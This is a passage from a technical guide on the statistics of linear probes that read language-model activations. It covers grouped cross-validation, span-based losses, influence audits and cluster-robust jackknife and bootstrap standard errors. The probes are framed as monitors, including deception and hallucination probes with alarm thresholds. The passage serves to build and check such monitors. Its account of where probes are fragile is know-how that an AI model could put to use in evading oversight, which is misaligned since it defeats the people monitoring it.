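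Grouped folds do not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary folds with folds that kept all variants of a problem together, and the AUCs of five models changed by at most 0.003. Detection was already near perfect, so leakage could hardly have raised it. Kirin found a larger difference in a probe that picks the best of several candidate answers. Its accuracy was 0.669 when 195 identifiers appeared on both sides of the split and 0.627 when none did, and a change in how ties were scored explains at most 0.008 of that gap. Hai and Li suggest using the gap between random and grouped folds as an easy way to measure leakage, but for contrastive pairs a gap in either direction is a warning.

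Each fold should hold out whole units of the largest kind that will be new when people use the probe. Holding out whole prompts is enough if people will write new prompts from known templates, but if the wording will also be new, the folds should hold out whole templates. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a set of written scenarios, using eight folds that each hold out one scenario type.

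The validation score also needs a deliberate choice of weighting. That paper averages accuracy over the eight folds, which gives every scenario type equal weight, but pools all the predictions for its combined plots, which gives every example equal weight. Fitting a probe with prompt weights but choosing $\lambda$ by average loss per token would still select a $\lambda$ that suits the long prompts.

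### Losses based on spans

Some loss functions change the unit without changing the dataset. The hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues use

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s\ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

where $s$ runs over the entity spans. The weight $c_i$ is 10 for a token inside a span and 1 for a background token. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1.

In a 500-token answer with 20 spans of 5 tokens each, entity tokens are 20% of the answer, and the factor of 10 raises their share of the weight to 71%. As $\omega$ approaches 1, the background tokens drop out of the loss. Each span then counts once, whatever its length, and only its highest-scoring token influences the coefficients. Obeso and colleagues chose to use the highest-scoring token because an error often sits in a small part of a span. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong,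 and copying the label to all the tokens would train the probe to flag "born" as well.

The maximum also matches their evaluation, which scores an entity by its highest token. But it doesn't correct the imbalance between answers. An answer with 40 entities still has twice the weight of one with 20, and an answer with no entities has no weight once $\omega$ reaches 1. Dividing each span's term by the number of spans in its answer would give answers equal weight.

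The deletion formulas do not apply to this loss, because removing a prompt can change which token has the highest score in other spans. The loss is also no longer convex for spans with label 1, so it may have several minima. Exact refits from the same starting point are a safer way to measure a group's effect on such a probe.

### What to do with a flagged group

Deleting a group is appropriate when its rows do not belong to the target population, for example because the text is truncated or nobody can establish the correct label. Deleting valid data discards evidence and can bias the test. If an auditor deletes the prompts whose removal most improves the held-out AUC, that AUC will rise partly by chance, so the auditor needs untouched test groups to check whether the probe improved.

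Down-weighting is milder than it looks. If the group keeps a fraction $1-t$ of its weight, the Newton step becomes

$$-t\,H^{-1}U^\top(I-tA)^{-1}r$$

For a residual pattern with eigenvalue $a$, removing a fraction $t$ of a prompt's weight has $t(1-a)/(1-ta)$ times the effect of deleting the prompt. When $a=0.6$, halving the weight therefore gives only 29% of the deletion effect, and getting half of the deletion effect requires cutting the weight to 0.29 of its original value.

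Collecting more data is slower but often better. To see which data to collect, suppose a quantity varies between templates, between prompts of one template and between tokens of one prompt, with variances $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. With $T$ templates, $P$ prompts per template and $n$ tokens per prompt, the variance of its mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{TP}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{TPn}$$

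The table uses hypothetical variances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Tokens per prompt | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.0303 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 0.0303 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 0.0302 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.0152 |

Every change doubles the number of tokens, but only new templates make a noticeable difference. Similarly, the performance of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes depended far more on the system prompt than on the choice of tokens.

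Paraphrasing existing prompts is an easy way to vary the wording. Hai and Li had a language model rewrite their sentence pairs and kept the 208 pairs that still contained both demographic markers. The distance between the two classes, relative to the spread within them, fell by about half, but the AUC hardly reflected this and stayed at 0.984 or higher. For age in GPT-2 Small, the distance fell from 18.8 to 7.6. The templates had made the classes look further apart than they are in more natural text.

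### Order of work

1. Choose the target, and set aside whole groups for the final test.
2. Correct wrong labels, and merge duplicates into one group.
3. Compute the weights from the group sizes, scale them to average 1, and standardise the activations with them.
4. Choose $\lambda$ and the layer with grouped folds, using a validation score that matches the target.
5. Refit on all the training groups with those settings.
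6. Repeat the prompt and template audits on the new probe.

The repeated audits often flag different groups, because the weights change $H$ and therefore every leverage. Long prompts lose influence, while short prompts and small templates gain it. If a small template now dominates, its weight is probably too large for the number of prompts it contains.

The new probe also needs a new alarm threshold, because refitting changes the intercept and the size of the coefficients. Comparing false-alarm rates for short, medium and long texts shows whether the refit has only moved errors from one length to another. If the old and new probes rank the held-out texts almost identically, the large groups were not distorting the ranking, and the simpler unweighted fit may be good enough for a monitor that only ranks texts.

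## Measuring the uncertainty of the refitted probe

Even a well-weighted probe would have come out differently if its developers had collected other prompts or written other templates. A standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. Statistics packages usually calculate standard errors for logistic regression from $H^{-1}$, which assumes independent rows. When each prompt supplies many similar tokens, these standard errors are usually much too small.

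For a mean with 20 tokens per prompt and $\rho=0.9$, the design effect is 18.1. Standard errors grow with its square root, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of about 4.3. The measured gap can be almost as large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors more than tripled after accounting for repeated sampling of the same question.

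Three methods allow for groups. All of them assume that different groups are independent, but allow any pattern of correlation within a group.

### The cluster-robust sandwich estimate

The sandwich estimate sums the contributions to the slope of the loss within each group, then squares the sum. Suppose a group has 20 tokens that each contribute 1. Squaring the contributions separately gives a total of 20, while squaring their sum gives 400. If half of the tokens contribute 1 and half contribute −1, the squared sum is 0.

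1. For each group, calculate $s_g=X_g^\top e_g$, the sum of its activations multiplied by their residuals.
2. If the probe has a penalty, subtract the average of these vectors from each one, because they add up to $\lambda\theta$ instead of zero.
3. Calculate the variance matrix

$$V=\frac{G}{G-1}\,H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_gs_g^\top\Big)H^{-1}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. The variance of a held-out score $\theta^\top x$ is then $x^\top Vx$.

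Many programs also multiply by $(n-1)/(n-d)$, where $n$ is the number of rows and $d$ is the number of coefficients. This factor is negative for a probe with more coefficients than rows, such as Hai and Li's probe on GPT-2 Small, so it should be left out.

$H^{-1}s_g$ is the first-order influence of group $g$ with the opposite sign. Apart from scaling and centring, the sandwich estimator is therefore a sum of squared first-order influences. These influences usually understate the effect of deleting a group.

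### The group jackknife

The group jackknife uses the deletion effects themselves. Let $q$ be any quantity calculated from the probe, and $q^{(g)}$ its value after deleting group $g$ and refitting. The estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(q)=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(q^{(g)}-q\big)^2$$

The formula sums the squared changes instead of averaging them because deleting one of many groups changes the result much less than drawing a new sample would. The mean of $G$ group values $z_g$ shows that this scaling is right. Deleting one value changes the mean by $(\bar z-z_g)/(G-1)$, and putting these changes into the formula gives the usual variance of a mean, $\sum_g(z_g-\bar z)^2/[G(G-1)]$.

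The deletion audit has already produced the numbers in this sum:

1. Take the change in $q$ for every prompt from the audit, including prompts with tiny effects.
2. Where the audit refitted the probe, use the exact change. Use the Newton step for the remaining prompts.
3. Square the changes, add them up, multiply by $(G-1)/G$ and take the square root.

For templates, the audit contains an exact refit for every group, so the second step is unnecessary.

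Suppose deleting any one of 999 prompts changes a held-out score by 0.01, and deleting the 1,000th changes it by 0.30. The standard error is 0.44, and the last prompt supplies 47% of the estimated variance. Without that prompt's contribution, the standard error would be 0.32. A standard error that depends so heavily on one prompt is itself imprecise, and reporting the prompt's effect next to it lets readers see this.

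Using the Newton step for every group gives the linearised jackknife, which needs no refits. The methods differ mainly in the change that they square:

| Method | Change for each group | Extra refits |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | First-order influence | None |
| Linearised jackknife | Newton step | None |
| Group jackknife | Exact refit | One per group |

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, prove the corresponding result for linear regression, where the jackknife variance estimator is a sandwich estimator that uses each group's residuals from the fit that excludes that group.

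### The group bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the collection of a new dataset by drawing groups at random from the existing one.

1. Draw $G$ groups with replacement, keeping all the rows of each. A group drawn twice counts twice.
2. Refit the probe and calculate $q$.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval.

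*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this kind of resampling for 100 prompts with 100 answers each. It draws 100 prompts at a time, keeping all the answers to each, and repeats the draw 2,000 times.

The width of the intervals depends on the unit that is resampled. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression, to 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, although the ranking was the same in all 10,000 samples. The increase is modest, as expected with only six comparisons per group.

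The bootstrap takes more computation than the jackknife when there are more bootstrap samples than groups. Each bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct groups, so with 1,000 prompts, each refit uses about 632 of them, some counted several times. If the probe has thousands of coefficients, such a fit can behave quite differently from a fit to all 1,000.

### Tests on logistic regression

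The most relevant comparison of these standard errors comes from economics. *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024) introduced the linearised jackknife and tested it on simulated data with a known answer.

MacKinnon and colleagues' main simulation had 12 to 72 clusters with an average of 500 rows each. With 24 clusters, the largest had 1,120 rows and the smallest had 163. A third of the clusters received a treatment that had no effect. Each row's label depended on a random number, and with probability 0.1 the row used its cluster's shared number instead of its own. Two rows in the same cluster therefore both used the shared number with probability 0.01, so the correlation between their errors was only 0.01. The test for a treatment effect was at the 5% level, so a reliable method should falsely find one in 5% of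 the 100,000 simulated datasets.

The usual sandwich estimator had a false positive rate of 6.4% to 11.4%, depending on the number of clusters. The jackknife and its linearised form both had rates of about 6.5% with 12 clusters and 5.5% with 72. These figures use critical values from the $t$ distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. Stata and R's sandwich package use the normal distribution by default for logistic regression, which gave even more false positives.

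Further simulations showed where the methods fail:

- **Few treated clusters.** When only two or three of 24 clusters received the treatment, all the $t$-tests gave far too many false positives.
- **Uneven sizes.** The sandwich deteriorated most as the clusters became more unequal.
- **Strong correlation.** Every $t$-test became less reliable as the correlation within clusters rose.
- **Rare labels.** When almost all labels were the same, the methods could disagree even with many rows.

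MacKinnon and colleagues also tested several versions of the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly multiplies each cluster's $s_g$ by 1 or −1 instead of resampling clusters. In the main simulation, the versions that set the treatment effect to zero when generating samples were more accurate than any $t$-test. These versions suit tests of a single coefficient, but probes are rarely fitted for that purpose.

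Two real datasets show how much the choice can matter. The first comes from a trial that offered pupils in some Israeli schools money for passing their final exams. The second relates university tuition fees in Canada's provinces to whether young men were enrolled as students. For the last two rows of the table, MacKinnon and colleagues added a made-up variable to the data 400,000 times and counted how often a test at the 5% level found that it had an effect.

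| | Cash rewards | Tuition fees |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,861 | 127,518 |
| Clusters | 34 schools | 10 provinces |
| Coefficient | 0.716 | −0.130 |
| Standard error, sandwich | 0.315 | 0.047 |
| Standard error, jackknife | 0.361 | 0.080 |
| Standard error, linearised jackknife | 0.359 | 0.080 |
| P-value, sandwich | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| P-value, jackknife | 0.056 | 0.138 |
| False positives, sandwich | 7.9% | 13.0% |
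| False positives, jackknife | 3.7% | 5.7% |

The tuition data resemble a probe dataset with many tokens and ten templates. The effect of fees looks clearly significant with the sandwich estimator, but under the jackknife the ten provinces provide little evidence for it. The linearised jackknife gave almost the same standard error as the full one with about 1/41 of the computation. MacKinnon and colleagues take a noticeable difference between the two as a sign that the linear approximation is poor and that none of the standard methods may be fully reliable.

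### More coefficients than groups

These simulations had at most 20 coefficients, but a probe can have thousands. If a probe has 4,096 coefficients and we refit it after deleting each of 1,000 prompts in turn, the resulting changes span at most 1,000 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,096 or more directions is zero, even though the probe is uncertain in those too. A table of standard errors for every coefficient would therefore misrepresent the uncertainty of the whole probe.

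It is better to report the uncertainty of a few quantities that people will use, such as the score of a held-out text, the AUC or the angle between two directions. The jackknife only requires recalculating the quantity after each deletion. It works best for quantities that change smoothly with the coefficients, so the AUC needs a reasonably large test set.

To measure uncertainty in the probe's direction, we can replace $q^{(g)}-q$ with the angle between the original and refitted coefficient vectors. If deleting any one of 1,000 prompts rotates the vector by 1°, the formula gives a typical error of about 32°. The direction can therefore be quite uncertain even if no single prompt affects it much.

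High dimensions also bias the variance estimates. Consider an unpenalised linear regression in which every group has the same leverage $a$ and the group errors are independent with equal variance. Fitting the regression reduces the variance of the residuals to $1-a$ times that of the errors. The sandwich uses these residuals, so its variance is too small by the same factor. The jackknife divides each residual by $1-a$, which makes its variance too large by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. At $a=0.5$, the sandwich variance is half the correct value and the jackknife variance is double. The jackknife refits still correctly measure the effect of deleting each group, but squaring those effects overstates the variance.

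*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) found about the same error in simulations with independent rows. The jackknife overestimated the variance by 10–15% when there was one coefficient for every ten rows, and its estimate was 2 to 2.5 times the true variance when there was one for every two rows.

A penalty does not solve the problem. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) studied the jackknife and the bootstrap for models that include penalised logistic regression. For independent Gaussian rows, the estimates were reliable only with many more rows than coefficients. With fewer rows than coefficients, they did not approach the correct value as both numbers grew, even at the best penalty. The paper averaged the error over all coefficients, so the estimate for one held-out score could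 be better or worse.

A simple way to check the jackknife standard errors is to split the prompts randomly into two halves, fit a probe to each half with half the original penalty, and calculate the standard error of each probe's score on held-out texts. The difference between the two scores on a text should typically be about the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If it is usually much smaller or larger, the standard errors are wrong for this dataset.

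### Bias from the penalty

All three methods measure how much the fitted probe varies, not how far the penalty moves it from the best coefficients for the population. As $\lambda$ grows, the coefficients and their standard errors shrink towards zero, so an extremely strong penalty would give a useless probe with almost no measured uncertainty.

An interval around a penalised score shows how much the score would vary if the same procedure, with the same $\lambda$, were run on other samples of the same size. Repeating the fit over a range of $\lambda$ shows how much the result depends on the penalty. If the developers chose $\lambda$ or the layer using the same data, the interval also leaves out the uncertainty from that choice, unless every refit repeats the choice.

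### Uncertainty from the test texts

An AUC also depends on which texts are in the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes once on 450 prompts and then draws 1,000 bootstrap samples from 2,474 separate test prompts. The resulting intervals are suitable for judging how well these particular probes work, but they cannot show how much the AUC would change with a different set of 450 training prompts.

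Deleting or resampling training groups while keeping the test set fixed measures how much the probe's test score varies with the choice of training prompts. If the training and test groups are independent, adding this variance to the variance from the test prompts gives a good approximation of the total. For example, standard errors of 0.02 from the training prompts and 0.03 from the test prompts give a total standard error of about 0.036. If the test set has several tokens or answers per prompt, the bootstrap has to draw whole prompts from the test set too.

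### Content crossed with templates

When groups are nested, it is enough to delete or resample the largest units that will be new in use. Crossed groups need more care, because two sentences can be related through their content, their template or both. The usual two-way estimate is

$$V=V_{\text{content}}+V_{\text{template}}-V_{\text{both}}$$

The last term treats each combination of content and template as a group. It is subtracted because the first two terms both include the variation within these combinations. For Hai and Li's data, the three terms need 84, 11 and 340 deletions. The combined estimate can be negative in small datasets, and the larger of the first two terms is then a safer choice. The critical value should reflect the smaller number of groups. With 11 frames, the $t$ distribution with ten degrees of freedom gives 2.23 instead of 1.96.

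The bootstrap can also resample both kinds of group together. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests language models that interpret the activations of other models, using 20 secret words with 300 samples each. The words share the same two sets of prompts. One analysis resamples only the words. Another resamples the words and both sets of prompts together, and keeps every combination of the drawn words and prompts. For a probe, a sentence whose profession is drawn twice and whose frame is drawn three times would count six times.

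### Very few templates

With only a few templates, no standard error for new wording is reliable. The earlier example with three templates had an estimate of 0.80 and deletion effects of 0, −0.20 and +0.13, which give a jackknife standard error of about 0.20. The 95% interval would run from 0.42 to 1.18 with the normal distribution, but it runs from −0.04 to 1.64 with the $t$ distribution for three groups. The wider interval better accounts for the small number of templates, but it still assumes that these three resemble a random sample of all possible wording.

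Bootstrapping over three templates is no better. One in 27 resamples, or 3.7%, consists of three copies of the template with the lowest result. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at the bottom, so the interval's lower end is that template's result alone. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on a normal approximation also fail in small evaluations with grouped questions, even after the standard adjustment for clusters.

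The problem is worse if all examples from a template have the same label. Two deceptive templates among many honest ones are like two treated clusters, where even the jackknife gave far too many false positives.

Resampling prompts within one template would give a narrow interval that applies only to new prompts with the same wording. In Noël's experiment, such an interval would have missed nearly all of the variation in direction between framings.

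Showing the result after each template is deleted, together with the result on that template's own texts, is more informative. It also helps to report two intervals, one from resampling templates and one from resampling only examples. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) report both in *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of how language models learn to complete sentences with the right name. For the template interval, they draw templates first and then examples within each template. On their stricter measure, this interval was above zero in only two of four models.

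### What a probe report should state

- The numbers of tokens, prompts and templates, in total and for each label.
- The unit of deletion or resampling, the method, and any settings that stayed fixed.
- A standard error or interval for each main result, and whether it covers the training texts, the test texts or both.
- The largest deletion effects for prompts, and the effect of every template if there are only a few.
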